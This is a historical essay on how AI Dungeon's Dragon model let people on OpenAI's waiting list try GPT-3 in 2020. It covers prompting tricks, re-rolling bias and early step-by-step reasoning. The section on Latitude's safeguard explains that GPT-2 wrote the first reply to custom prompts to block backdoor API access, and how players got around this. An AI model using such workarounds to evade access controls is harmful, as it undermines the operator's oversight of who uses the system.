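# How AI Dungeon's Dragon model gave the public early access to GPT-3 in 2020

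## GPT-3's restricted release and the game that ran on it

In the summer of 2020, OpenAI let only approved applicants use its new language model, GPT-3. But anyone could use a version of it by subscribing to AI Dungeon, a text game made by Latitude, a small company in Utah. People still waiting for OpenAI's approval used the game to try the model.

### What a language model does with a prompt

A language model continues the text a person gives it, called the prompt. It processes text in tokens, units that are usually a word or part of one, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is long enough. The probabilities come from training, in which the model processes an enormous amount of writing and the training procedure repeatedly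 adjusts its parameters (the numbers that make up the model) to give a higher probability to the words that actually came next. In an example from 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*, a history of AI Dungeon, the prompt is "Would you prefer chicken or", and a model of this kind will probably add "beef?" or "fish?" rather than the name of something inedible.

This procedure doesn't tie the model to one kind of writing. After the opening of a ghost story, the most likely continuation is more of the story. After a question and the word "Answer", the most likely continuation is an answer, and after the first lines of a computer program, it is more code. So the user sets the task by writing the start of a document that would naturally continue with the text they want.

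Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They tested the model on tasks such as translation, three-digit arithmetic and unscrambling words, specifying each task entirely through the prompt and never adjusting the model's parameters for it. The prompt held an instruction alone, an instruction with one worked example, or an instruction with as many examples as would fit within the model's 2,048-token limit, typically 10 to 100. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with the instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. Results on other tasks were more mixed, and the model struggled, for instance, to judge whether one sentence followed from another.

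Developers had usually adapted a trained model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower set of texts, often thousands of examples or more. Unlike a prompt, which changes only the model's input, fine-tuning changes the model itself. Latitude later fine-tuned GPT-3 for its game, but players still steered it with prompts.

GPT-3's largest version has 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the 1.5 billion in its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2. Gwern, a writer who experimented with GPT-3 during the beta, found it not just better than GPT-2 but different in kind. Brown and colleagues also trained smaller versions, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that worked examples in the prompt often helped the larger models more. Anyone curious about what was new in GPT-3 therefore had good reason to want the largest version.

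### OpenAI's private beta

OpenAI at first held back the full-sized GPT-2, citing fears that people would use it to write misleading news or impersonate others. In November 2019 it published the model's weights, the file that holds its trained parameters. Anyone could then download them, and OpenAI had no way to take them back.

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights. On 11 June 2020 it announced an API, through which outside software sends text to a model on OpenAI's computers and receives text back (OpenAI, 2020). Unlike AI systems with a single use, OpenAI described the API as a general-purpose "text in, text out" interface that customers could try on virtually any task in English. Customers could also have a model trained further on their own examples. The first customers included the companies Algolia, Quizlet and Reddit, along with researchers at the Middlebury Institute.

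The API opened as a private beta, so people had to apply and wait for approval. OpenAI said it would end access for obviously harmful uses, such as harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing (faking a grassroots movement). It also said it was not opening the API to everyone at once because it could not foresee every consequence of the technology.

OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the model. Selling access would help pay for its research. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations other than big companies could have used the weights. An API would also let OpenAI respond to misuse. The company wrote that broadening access gradually felt "inherently safer" than publishing a model "where access cannot be adjusted" if harmful applications emerged.

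This last argument is reasonable, since OpenAI can cut off a customer who turns out to be running a spam operation, which it could never do to someone with a copy of GPT-2 on a hard disk. But the argument is strongest when OpenAI knows who is using the model and for what. In the version of its announcement online at the end of July 2020, OpenAI wrote that it had so far run the beta with users it had "individually vetted", which further reduced the odds of misuse.

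### Who had to wait

In July 2020, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* reported that OpenAI had begun "drip-feeding" GPT-3 to selected people who had asked for access. Their demonstrations spread quickly on social media, and the queue grew. By late August, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications, according to a ZDNet article that the start-up Flowrite quoted in its account of getting access in five days. Others waited much longer, and OpenAI did not drop the waiting list until 18 November 2021, about seventeen months after the announcement, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021).

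Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two prominent critics of language models, were among those who did not get access. Marcus is an entrepreneur and emeritus professor at New York University, where Davis is a computer scientist. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article of 22 August 2020, they wrote that OpenAI had put them off "indefinitely despite repeated requests" while giving access widely to the media. They called this a serious breach of scientific ethics. They do not report what reason, if any, OpenAI gave. Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague with access, ran their tests for them.

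Each test was a short scene that stopped where common sense should suggest what happens next. In one, "you" pour a glass of cranberry juice, absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice, cannot smell anything because of a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer whose suit trousers are stained decides to wear a bathing suit to court, and a bailiff escorts the lawyer in without comment. Summers-Stay ran most of the prompts twice, at two levels of temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word. At 0.7, the drinker survived but was stopped by the look on a brother's face. Marcus and Davis also scored this as a failure, since the brother had no reason to be alarmed.

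In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) counted 71 of 157 runs as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They call these figures "essentially meaningless", so the results don't show that GPT-3 gets common sense right about half the time. They had designed the prompts to be hard, and some were near duplicates. The two critics, who had no access to GPT-3 of their own, had also tried the prompts beforehand on AI Dungeon and discarded those that the game handled reasonably.

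The failures that Marcus and Davis reported may partly reflect the wording of the prompts. They found that GPT-3 got the juice question right after a longer prompt, which announced a series of questions about dangerous mixtures and offered two answers to choose from. This could mean that GPT-3 had the knowledge but needed the right wording. Marcus and Davis reply that nobody can know in advance which wording will work, so nobody can rely on the answer. Both observations seem partly right, and finding out how much the wording matters requires trying many versions. That is hard to do through a colleague's account, and Marcus and Davis complained that OpenAI's decision had limited them to a small number of examples. They could run the tests themselves only after the API had opened to the public. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) tried 80 of the prompts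 on a newer version of the model and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed replies, a slight improvement by their strict standard.

### From a hackathon to Dragon

AI Dungeon began as a hackathon project in the spring of 2019. Nick Walton, then a student at Brigham Young University, had recently taken up Dungeons & Dragons, a game in which a human referee improvises the consequences of the players' decisions. Walton wanted a computer to play the referee, and used a small version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The model wrote both the story and a menu of actions, one of which began "You attack me with a slice of bread". A few thousand people played the game.

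When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 that November, Walton rebuilt the game around it. He fine-tuned the model on interactive stories from ChooseYourStory.com and replaced the menu with an empty text field. Players could now type anything, and the model would continue the story.

The new version came out in December 2019 and was expensive to host. It ran on Google Colab, a service that lets people run code on Google's machines, and each session downloaded a five-gigabyte copy of the model, with the charges billed to Walton. Walton, writing in Game Developer, put the charges at over $20,000 within a few days; 50 Years of Text Games gives a final figure of $50,000 in three days and says a university laboratory paid the first part. Walton took the game offline until fans found a way to share the file among themselves. He then founded Latitude with his brother Alan and turned the game into a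 web and mobile app. It had 100,000 players in its first week and more than a million by February 2020, and Latitude raised $750,000 before the pandemic, according to Publishers Weekly (2020).

Latitude had needed nobody's permission to use GPT-2, which it could run on machines of its own choosing. But GPT-3 was available only through OpenAI's API, so Latitude had to become an approved customer and pass the model's output on to its players.

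OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3, and Latitude began switching some players to it as a test. Walton told Publishers Weekly that these players noticed the difference at once and that many offered to pay for it. Latitude released the paid model, Dragon, in July 2020. In the launch post on the AI Dungeon blog, Walton wrote that it came after several weeks of work with OpenAI, including comparison tests and fine-tuning on data from the game. (50 Years of Text Games dates Dragon to June, perhaps because testing had started by then, but Mind Matters (2020) quoted the post in July as a new announcement.) Walton shared a long, coherent story as an example but acknowledged that it "may be slightly cherry picked". AI researcher Janelle Shane provided some outside support for the improvement. She had played the GPT-2 version as a goose, and when she repeated the experiment in July 2020, she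 found the game much more consistent about her having wings and a beak.

Dragon cost $10 a month after a free first week. Sotala (2020), in *GPT-3 space opera*, explains that players only had to start the premium trial and turn Dragon on in the settings. Sotala wrote an opening about a prince in command of a colonising fleet, and the game then generated a ship of space marines, its crew list and its orders from the Emperor. Sotala wrote that it felt "scary" to see fitting replies to things one had just made up.

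People who did not pay got Griffin, the free model, and an "energy" bar that ran down as they played and slowly refilled. Accounts of what Griffin was differed. In *GPT-3* (2020), a post of 23 July, one blogger described the default model as a hybrid of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the games scholar Mitchell later described Griffin as GPT-2. Walton, who was in the best position to know, said in July 2020 that the free game had moved to a smaller version of GPT-3. Griffin gave players lower-quality adventures than Dragon, and it was close to useless as evidence of what OpenAI's largest model could do, because Brown and colleagues had found that much of a model's performance depended on its size.

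OpenAI had approved Latitude, which held the key, the code that identifies a customer's software to the API. The players had no key and had not applied for access. OpenAI knew about the arrangement and promoted AI Dungeon in its marketing materials as an example of what its technology could do, as Simonite (2021) reports in *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*. By the end of August the game had over a million players a month, many times the number of people in OpenAI's queue. The blogger who wrote on 23 July told readers that the API was closed but that they could try a version of GPT-3 on AI Dungeon, which "can be used for anything". This was nearly right, although Latitude had added a partial safeguard against such use, which Walton (2020) disclosed on 2 August. A person on the waiting list still needed only a subscription to type in a text and have GPT-3 continue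 it.

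## How players put general questions to GPT-3 through the game

Players could put questions to GPT-3 without programming. They subscribed to AI Dungeon or started the free trial, then switched on Dragon in the settings. When starting a new game, they chose the custom prompt option, which let them write their own opening instead of using a ready-made setting such as fantasy or cyberpunk. They described a scene in which someone answers questions, then typed a question and read what the game wrote next. If the reply was poor, they could discard it and get another with one click, which they called re-rolling.

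One user of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, recommended asking questions through AI Dungeon to get an idea of GPT-3 "until the API access goes through". The user suggested a prompt like "you are a programmer with a computer that answers your questions", adding that the room has no doors and that nobody comes in or out. In the user's example, the question is which command lists the hidden files in a directory, and the output is the correct answer, "ls -a". The user also advised lowering the randomness setting (the temperature), since a question with one right answer needs less variety than a story.

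### Why a made-up scene helped

GPT-3 only continued text, so a question worked only if an answer was the most likely continuation. That was far from certain in AI Dungeon, because Latitude had fine-tuned Dragon on text adventures, where a question may just as well lead to a riddle or a fight. When the story includes a computer that answers questions, a short, correct reply is the natural next line. The sealed room probably helped too, since less can happen to interrupt the questions when nobody can come in.

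The choice of character mattered for a similar reason. GPT-3 imitates both the foolish and the clever answers in its training text, so players liked to interview a character whom any author would write as intelligent. The physicist Stephen Hawking was a favourite.

Replies only had to suit the story, so they could be false. One player, who interviewed an "AI" character about its abilities, noticed that hard questions often led to an evasion, such as the computer switching off. When the player asked for the square root of 120, the character gave 10.71 (it is about 10.95). The player asked why a huge neural network was worse at this than a calculator, and the character said this was because it had been trained on "a corpus of romance novels". That explanation suited the fictional machine but was not true of GPT-3.

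Derek Au, who was still waiting for API access, asked Dragon about ceramics and art and published the replies in *GPT-3* on 31 July 2020. Asked what kind of art to make, the game suggested sculpting something dear to us, and the conversation soon settled on a plate. In another game, Au's pots kept vanishing in the kiln. When Au asked why, the game made another pot vanish and gave no reason. It ended the story with "The rest of your days are spent as an accountant" after one last pot shattered.

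### How the method spread

The blogger who recommended AI Dungeon on 23 July was unimpressed at first, but got better answers after switching to Dragon, lowering the randomness and putting a few worked examples before each kind of question. In *GPT-3*, the blogger reports two questions that test whether the model can handle an ambiguous phrase. The model answered that a bear was in the jungle when a man in the jungle went outside and shot it in his pajamas, but that a spider was in the pajamas when the man squished it in his pajamas. Both answers are sensible, although the two sentences have the same grammar. But the model also answered that an elephant is larger than Venus, and it kept failing on similar comparisons even after examples.

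A Reddit user with access to the official API tried the blogger's questions and got a better result on one or two of them, so the blogger suspected that the game was steering GPT-3 towards a certain style of answer.

Sotala, whose space opera had come from AI Dungeon, started a thread on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, to collect people's results with GPT-3. The thread included demonstrations from both the API and AI Dungeon. One entry was a screenshot from an anonymous image board. A player had given a character fake wolf ears and asked her to explain formal logic, and she had used the ears in her example. Sotala warned that the screenshot could be fake and found it hard to believe even after seeing all the other results.

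In *To what extent is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2020) asked LessWrong readers for evidence and contributed several long interviews with Dragon. The post also explained how to use GPT-3 without API access, so anyone who doubted the transcripts could try to produce their own.

On 2 August, one person told Walton they had seen more GPT-3 demonstrations from AI Dungeon than from the official API. This was an impression from social media, and nobody seems to have counted, but it is plausible because people could subscribe in minutes, while OpenAI's approval could take months.

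### The interview with "Stephen Hawking"

In January 2020, Marcus argued that GPT-2 had no more understanding of what it was talking about than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and gave examples of GPT-2 writing nonsense. One person who answered Turner's question tried the same kinds of example on Dragon. The prompt introduced Hawking as a very smart man who "answers your questions clearly and correctly", even when the questions are silly.

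The player first asked how many cookies there are on two plates with one cookie each, and Hawking replied that there were two, of course. When asked about three plates, Hawking called the question more difficult and answered eight. GPT-3, which was writing Hawking's lines, then continued without waiting for the player. It wrote a line in which "you" politely disagreed and pointed out that three plates with one cookie each make three cookies, and then had Hawking agree. When the player next asked about three plates with two cookies each, Hawking answered six.

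Hawking answered the other questions well. He said that an anvil would crush your foot and that a bottle of hydrochloric acid would kill you. When told that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, he correctly said that A is bigger than C. The player reported re-rolling only once, when the game froze, and concluded that Marcus was wrong and that GPT-3 had some common sense, though less than an adult human.

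The player also took the cookie exchange to mean that GPT-3 knew more than it let on. This is a fair reading, since the player had not supplied the right number. But GPT-3 may also have been following a common pattern in written dialogue, in which a wrong answer is followed by a correction. Testing whether the model could tell right answers from wrong ones would have required running the scene many times and counting how often "you" objected to a correct answer.

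Turner's own interviews with Hawking have a similar mixture of right and wrong answers. Turner asked what happens to a bullet fired straight up, without air resistance, if gravity stops after three seconds. Hawking answered correctly that it never comes back. He gave the same answer for gravity that stops after five minutes, though an ordinary bullet would have landed by then. Turner told him this was wrong and asked again, and Hawking said the bullet would fall. Since there were only two possible outcomes, the correction had more or less revealed the answer.

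But Hawking's next answer is harder to explain that way. Turner asked how long gravity would have to act for the bullet to fall back, and Hawking said about two minutes. That was about right, since by Turner's calculation gravity slows the bullet by about 1,176 metres per second in that time, which is close to the muzzle velocity of a fast modern rifle. Shortly afterwards, though, Hawking claimed that a bullet would never come back if gravity lasted three minutes, which contradicted his previous answer.

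### What re-rolling did to the evidence

Most readers saw only the finished transcripts. One Hacker News user who had tried GPT-3 through AI Dungeon readily believed that the impressive examples were real, but pointed out that players could easily undo a bad reply and try again, and that "the transcript doesn't save the mistakes."

A few re-rolls can greatly increase the chance of getting a good reply. If a model gives a good reply with probability p, the chance of at least one good reply in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Turner asked Dragon how Bob, who is only pretending to read a French book, would respond to a friend who wants a summary. Turner judged about 30% of the replies decent. At that rate, a player who tries up to five times will get a decent reply 83% of the time. A reader who sees only the last attempt might conclude that the model nearly always answers such questions well.

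One LessWrong user could not get GPT-3 to say how many cookies are on four plates with two on each. Another user posted a version formatted as "Exercise 11" in a textbook, with the right answer underneath. The first user then tried that version on AI Dungeon and needed 20 attempts to get the answer eight. Most of the other replies gave four or listed several answers. Even the reply with the right answer stated that there were four cookies, "so the answer is 8".

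Turner handled this better than most by marking re-rolled answers. It took two re-rolls for Hawking to say that a fire lit in a forest would keep burning, because the model had first written that there was no oxygen. Turner also reported that many re-rolls never produced the right answer to a question about how many cakes a 25-year-old has received, given two every birthday and one stolen. The right answer was 49, and Hawking's was 586.

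Still, there is a good argument for re-rolling. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* (2021) states the rule that sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A wrong answer may come from a clumsy prompt or an unlucky choice of words, while a right answer that the model could hardly have hit by chance must reflect something it learned. A single failure therefore proves little, which weakened many confident dismissals of GPT-3.

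But a correct answer is weaker evidence when it is easy to guess. The question about A and C has two likely answers, so random guessing would get it right at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time. Even a sum like six plus eight has only a few dozen plausible answers, because a model given small numbers tends to reply with small numbers. Three correct answers in ten attempts would still be well above chance for that sum, but one in 20 would not. The argument therefore supports re-rolling only if people also report how many attempts they made, which few did.

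Re-rolling also changed later replies, because everything the player kept became part of the text that GPT-3 continued. One LessWrong user used this as a technique, starting with about four question-and-answer examples, asking another question, re-rolling until the answer was good, and repeating this about three times. The user found that the model then did much better than if a person had written all the examples in advance. This was a legitimate way to get useful answers, but in a transcript made this way, the player's choices have already guided the model toward good answers.

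### Asking a character to explain each step

Players' most important discovery was a way to make GPT-3 better at arithmetic. Brown and colleagues had found that the model was poor at multiplication. According to Gwern, users of the API and of AI Dungeon discovered in July 2020 that it could often solve such problems if they set up a dialogue in which a character worked through them one step at a time. Some of these users were on 4chan, an anonymous image board with a long-running discussion of AI Dungeon. In one thread, players talked to Holo, a wolf goddess from a series of Japanese novels. In another, players did arithmetic using a scenario with Lilly, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*.

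For example, a character asked to multiply 17 by 24 without explaining must produce 408 immediately. A character who explains can first write that 17 × 20 is 340, then that 17 × 4 is 68, and finally add the two. Each step is easier than the whole problem, and the earlier results are already in the text when the model reaches the last one. Gwern suggests that this matters because GPT-3 has no other working memory for partial results. Gwern also speculates that the model will not usually write out every step unless the prompt calls for it, because people rarely do.

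*NN Inner Monologue* also gives a simple model of the gain. Suppose a problem takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability P, and any error makes the answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer is then P^n. With five steps, raising P from 90% to 99% raises that chance from 59% to 95%. Gwern estimates that getting the same improvement just by enlarging the model might take more than ten times the scale.

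This very simplified model assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them, whereas GPT-3 did correct Hawking's eight cookies. It also implies that explanation can make an answer less reliable. If a player splits five steps into ten smaller ones, each has to succeed about 95% of the time to get back to 59%. More steps therefore help only if each one is easy enough, which might be why the trick did little for small models. Gwern reports that it seemed to work only in models with more than about 80 billion parameters, and suggests that smaller ones made too many errors at each step to benefit. In the summer of 2020, a player on Griffin would therefore probably have missed the trick, and Dragon was where people without API access could find it.

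In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT-3 Directly* (2020), a LessWrong user named Robertson used AI Dungeon to sum a list of numbers by recursion, which means solving a problem by reducing it to a smaller version of itself. For example, the sum of 4, 7 and 2 is 4 plus the sum of 7 and 2. Robertson first got GPT-3 to describe the procedure, then ran two games in separate tabs, one to pick out the first number on the list and the other to keep the running total. A full run worked with two re-rolls, both after replies that were not answers, though the model still had trouble adding large numbers.

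When another subscriber pasted Robertson's opening question into Dragon, it gave a muddled reply about counting the items and finding the top one. Robertson replied that the subscriber had given up too early and that "You can teach it." This is probably true, but GPT-3 did not produce the results of Robertson's experiment alone. A person also decided which game should do what and passed the results along. Another commenter predicted that people would mostly share the examples in which this human work was hardest to see.

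### Who found it first

Alex Reisner summarizes his April 2026 Atlantic article, *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI "Reasoning"*, by saying that AI companies are "just copying a trick that was invented by gamers on 4chan in 2020". AI companies now train models to write out their steps before they answer, so if he is right, one of the industry's most valuable techniques came from players of a text game. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one shot in May 2026.

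There is decent evidence that the 4chan players were early. Gwern's bibliography of the subject, the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, runs from newest to oldest and places their threads just before two tweets of 17 July 2020 by a user called kleptid, who had GPT-3 check possible answers one after another. The threads are dated only by year, so the order is uncertain, but they are probably the oldest records of the trick with GPT-3 that Gwern has found.

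It is harder to show that the players were the only inventors. Gwern credits users of the API as well as players, and at least one API user published a version of the trick that summer. On Hacker News, a user called blixt described getting GPT-3 to write an "internal monolog" in brackets before each answer. When asked why Bill Gates became the first president of the United States, the model wrote in brackets that George Washington was the first president, then answered that Gates wasn't president. People with API access also had a head start of several weeks, and some may have noticed the same thing without posting it. The broader idea was older, as the directory includes 2017 work by Ling and colleagues on a system that learned to solve and explain algebra problems. The novelty in 2020 was that a large general model would do this with only a prompt.

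"Copying" also suggests that later researchers got the idea from 4chan, but the dates alone can't establish that. Gwern writes that several academic groups "rediscovered" the technique, under names such as "scratchpad" and "chain-of-thought". Several people could easily have arrived at it separately, since schools teach pupils to show their working.

The early users did not measure the effect. Blixt's examples had no matching set of answers without the monologue. One reply on Hacker News suggested a useful test, having the model give its explanation after the answer to see how the accuracy changed. Wei and colleagues tested the effect systematically in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, published in January 2022. They compared models' scores on the same benchmark questions with and without worked-out steps in the prompt's examples. The players had seen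 the effect about eighteen months earlier, but nobody could have told from re-rolled conversations with a game character how large it was or how often it failed.

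## Latitude's safeguard and the tests it distorted

On 2 August 2020, Walton told the people testing GPT-3 through AI Dungeon that some of the replies had come from GPT-2. In a Twitter thread (nickwalton00, 2020), he called the game a great way to see GPT-3 power an application but a poor test of the model's general abilities. One reason was that "The first generation of any custom prompt is actually GPT-2." Latitude did this, he wrote, "to prevent backdoor access to the OpenAI API". He did not say in the thread when Latitude introduced the safeguard or whether OpenAI had asked for it.

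### Which model wrote which reply

A player who chose the custom option typed an opening and started the game. GPT-2 then added a passage before the player had taken any action, as Walton explained when a reader asked what "first" meant. Next, the player typed an action or a question. On Dragon, GPT-3 received the opening, GPT-2's passage and the player's new line as one text and continued it. GPT-3 also wrote all the later replies.

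This would frustrate someone who pasted in a question as the opening and wanted one answer, because GPT-2 would write that answer. GPT-2 would also respond if the person started a new game for the next question, or if an outsider's program opened a new game for every request. Latitude may have been most worried about such programs, which could have turned a cheap subscription into a substitute for the API.

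GPT-3 still handled longer conversations. When players began by introducing Stephen Hawking, for instance, GPT-2 continued only the introduction, and GPT-3 answered their questions after that. These players got past the safeguard without knowing it existed, and anyone who did know about it could get past it by typing another line.

Players could apparently also get around the safeguard by choosing a ready-made setting and then editing its opening. One LessWrong user, who kept getting weak replies despite paying for Dragon, decided that the custom option must be using the free model and found that this method gave better results. This fits Walton's account, which mentions GPT-2 only for custom prompts, although the user was wrong about which weaker model was involved.

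GPT-2's passage could still make even a long conversation somewhat worse, because it stayed in the text and a foolish reply makes further foolish ones more likely. Players could re-roll or edit the passage, but few knew that a different model had written it.

### Harth's accidental test

One player had already run into the safeguard by accident. In *The “AI Dungeons” Dragon Model is heavily path dependent*, Harth (2020) set out to learn how often GPT-3 gives good answers to ethical questions. The prompt introduced an interview with Amalia Torres, a philanthropist and utilitarian known for precise, brief answers. The interviewer asked her whether to murder someone for no reason or leave them alive, and then whether to save a drowning child. The third question was a choice between button A, which kills ten random people, and button B, which saves ten random children from malaria.

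Harth built up the interview turn by turn, re-rolling Amalia's first two answers until they were good, and then collected ten replies to the button question. Amalia chose button B in seven of them, and the other three were non-answers, such as a silence. Harth then pasted the same interview, word for word, into a new game as a single prompt and collected ten more replies. Amalia chose button B in only one, after first naming button A, and recommended pressing both in two others.

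This was strange, because a language model should treat the same text the same way regardless of who wrote it. Harth had expected the two methods to give similar results and reported the discrepancy without suggesting a cause.

Readers suggested several explanations. One was fairly confident that Latitude wrapped the player's input in other text before sending it, so that an interview pasted in all at once would reach GPT-3 in a different form. Another thought that Dragon might be imitating the jokes of human game masters, which would make some of its apparent mistakes deliberate. Walton's thread then showed that the results differed because Harth had compared two different models. In the pasted version, Amalia's answer about the buttons was the first reply to a custom prompt, so it came from GPT-2. In the version built up by turns, GPT-2 wrote only her answer about murder, and GPT-3 wrote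 the rest.

A commenter who linked to the thread jokingly gave Harth partial marks for not proposing an explanation, and gave zero to the reader with the wrapping theory. The zero was a little harsh, since that reader had also warned that the effect might come from Dragon and not from GPT-3 itself.

Before Walton explained the difference between the two methods, the evidence for it depended on how the replies were counted. If both methods were equally likely to yield button B, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as seven out of ten against one out of ten about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). But there were only ten replies per condition, and one person judged them. Three of the pasted-prompt replies were "The one that saves more lives", which describes button B without naming it. If these count as choosing B, the comparison is seven against four, and the p-value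 rises from about 0.02 to about 0.37.

Harth had also picked the earlier answers by re-rolling, so the first run started from an unusually sensible Amalia. To check whether this mattered, Harth ran the experiment again, restarted once and then kept the first answers. This Amalia was less sensible. She said that a person in danger of dying anyway might as well die by her hand, though she then decided to leave them alive, and she thought that saving the drowning child was not "such a good idea either". When Harth continued this interview turn by turn, five replies to the button question chose B, three chose A and two were non-answers, but only one reply clearly chose B when Harth pasted the interview in.

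The two runs together give 12 out of 20 against 2 out of 20, with a p-value of about 0.002 on the strict count. In the second run, all ten replies to the pasted prompt also began with "(Sigh)" or "Oh", while the others were much more varied. Given the small numbers and loose scoring, these results alone would leave some doubt, but Walton's explanation predicts just this pattern.

Harth published the experiment on 21 July, so Latitude had probably introduced the safeguard by then, at least twelve days before Walton mentioned it. Since nearly all the pasted-prompt replies were re-rolls, the game probably used GPT-2 again whenever a player re-rolled the first reply.

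### Which other tests it affected

Harth concluded that the first reply was the only part of someone else's conversation that others could easily replicate, because they could paste in everything before it. It was also the only reply that GPT-2 wrote, so the safeguard did the most harm to people trying to check a result they had seen online.

The subscriber who entered Robertson's question as a custom prompt was probably one of them. If the safeguard was running, GPT-2 wrote the muddled reply. Robertson's advice to keep going was good, though neither Robertson nor the subscriber knew that the next reply would come from a much larger model.

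The safeguard may also have affected which prompts Marcus and Davis chose, since they had screened them on AI Dungeon. If they entered each scene as a custom prompt and read only the first reply, they were screening against GPT-2, and some of the prompts they kept may have been easier for GPT-3 than they intended. The safeguard could not have affected the replies they scored for their published results, because those did not come from the game.

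On 19 August, Turner added a correction to the LessWrong post on GPT-3's reasoning, explaining that the interview used Dragon in custom mode, where GPT-2 had written the first reply. This matters little for Hawking's answers about the bullet, which came later. Turner had also found that Hawking gave good answers only after many unrelated physics questions. The safeguard might explain why the first reply was poor, but GPT-3 wrote the later ones, so the rest of the warm-up questions must have helped in some other way. Perhaps a run of good answers made another good one more likely.

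### How Dragon differed from GPT-3

Even after the first reply, a player on Dragon was not using plain GPT-3. When someone asked about other differences, Walton listed four, and said that Latitude had also chosen its settings to suit the game. Each of the four could change the result of a test:

- **Fine-tuning on text adventures.** A character who gives a bizarre answer may be continuing an adventure, so the answer is weak evidence that GPT-3 lacks the knowledge.
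- **Disabled tokens.** Latitude blocked certain tokens to improve the replies or make them safer. When software blocks a token, the probabilities of the others rise to fill the gap. Suppose the right answer begins with a blocked token that had a probability of 60%, and a wrong one begins with a token at 20%. The wrong one then rises to 50%. Walton did not say which tokens Latitude had blocked.
- **Shortened replies.** The game cut replies off at certain points, for instance by removing a trailing sentence. If a character was working through a problem, the missing sentence could be the one with the answer. The cuts could also make the model look better by removing the place where it began to ramble.
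- **A shorter context.** The game gave the model only about the last 1,000 tokens of the story, or roughly 750 English words, while GPT-3 could take 2,048. If each worked example is 50 tokens long, about 40 fit into GPT-3's full limit but only 20 into the game's. In a long interview, the instruction to answer clearly and correctly could drop out of the text without the player noticing.

The shorter context had one advantage for testers, which was that GPT-2's opening passage eventually dropped out as well.

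Fine-tuning may well have helped Dragon keep a character consistent, and a blocked token could have prevented a bad answer, so a tester could not correct for these differences by assuming that GPT-3 itself was always somewhat better. The fine-tuning lends some support to the suspicion in *GPT-3* that the game steered the model's style, but one or two better answers from an API user were too few to show how much this mattered, especially as the two people's settings may have differed.

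A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, another LessWrong post, blamed AI Dungeon users for most of the confusion over which model people were testing. The commenter wrote that regular API users usually said when they were not using davinci, OpenAI's name for the largest GPT-3 model. AI Dungeon users could not be as clear because they did not know what the game did with their text, and before 2 August even careful players who reported every setting they knew of would have left out the most important one.

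### The engine change in late July

Dragon also changed while people were testing it. In a Reddit thread started by the player PurdSurv, subscribers complained that the model had suddenly become much worse. One had been running long, coherent stories for over a week, but now their character went to visit the king and became the king. This player then tried five standard adventures. In four, the character died within three actions, and in the fifth the character finished the quest in one action and retired as a blacksmith two lines later. Another player said the problem was worst on 29 and 30 July. Some Griffin users noticed a decline too.

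A Latitude developer replied that the cause appeared to be "an engine change that OpenAI did" and thanked the players for pointing it out. Latitude apparently hadn't known about the drop in quality until its customers complained. In patch notes that a player quoted in PurdSurv's thread, Latitude described the drop as unintended and said it was working with OpenAI on a fix. Later commenters reported that Dragon was back to normal or at least improving.

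Latitude's confirmation makes the complaints much more credible. Alone, they would be weak evidence, because players remember their best stories and one new subscriber noticed no difference. But nobody measured the drop, and it is unclear from the patch notes what OpenAI had changed. Anyone who tested Dragon in those few days may have got worse answers than the same prompt and settings would have produced a week earlier.

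The change came too late to explain Harth's results, but it gave players another reason to distrust what they were getting. One LessWrong user suspected that Latitude had quietly replaced Dragon to save money, or was switching models when its servers were busy. Another proposed testing the model by asking for the Earth's point of view. GPT-3 would supposedly speak as the Earth, alone in the sky near the Sun, while GPT-2 would carry on with a story. There is no evidence that Latitude replaced Dragon in this way, but the suspicion was reasonable, since the game did use a weaker model for some replies and had not told its subscribers.

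### The dispute over disclosure

One subscriber replied to Walton that they had bought the premium version "specifically to get GPT-3" and asked where Latitude had disclosed that it used GPT-2. They pointed out that Walton had written a whole blog post about GPT-3 in Dragon. That launch post, on the AI Dungeon blog, describes Dragon as "GPT-3 based" but does not mention that GPT-2 wrote any of the replies.

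Walton answered that GPT-2 handled "an extremely small number of requests" and that basically the entire game ran on GPT-3. This was a good defence where ordinary players were concerned. Someone who wrote a custom opening and then took 99 actions would get one reply out of 100 from GPT-2, and someone who chose a ready-made setting would get none. But someone who started a new game for every question would get only GPT-2 replies. The safeguard most affected people who had subscribed to test GPT-3, so the average over all players was a weak answer to this subscriber.

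Latitude had a reason to keep quiet about the safeguard, since anyone who knew of it could get past it with one extra line. But the secrecy meant that people paid for GPT-3 and published GPT-2's mistakes under its name. Latitude could have avoided much of this by labelling the first reply, though that would have made the safeguard easier to evade. It could also have refused to answer single questions, but these would have been hard to tell apart from the openings of ordinary stories.

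Some people took the news well, and one thanked Walton for the transparency. Another suggested that the game should state that GPT-2 wrote the first reply, and Walton agreed to add this "to reduce confusion". No record of such a notice has turned up, though a line of text on a game's menu could easily have been added and removed without anyone saving a copy.

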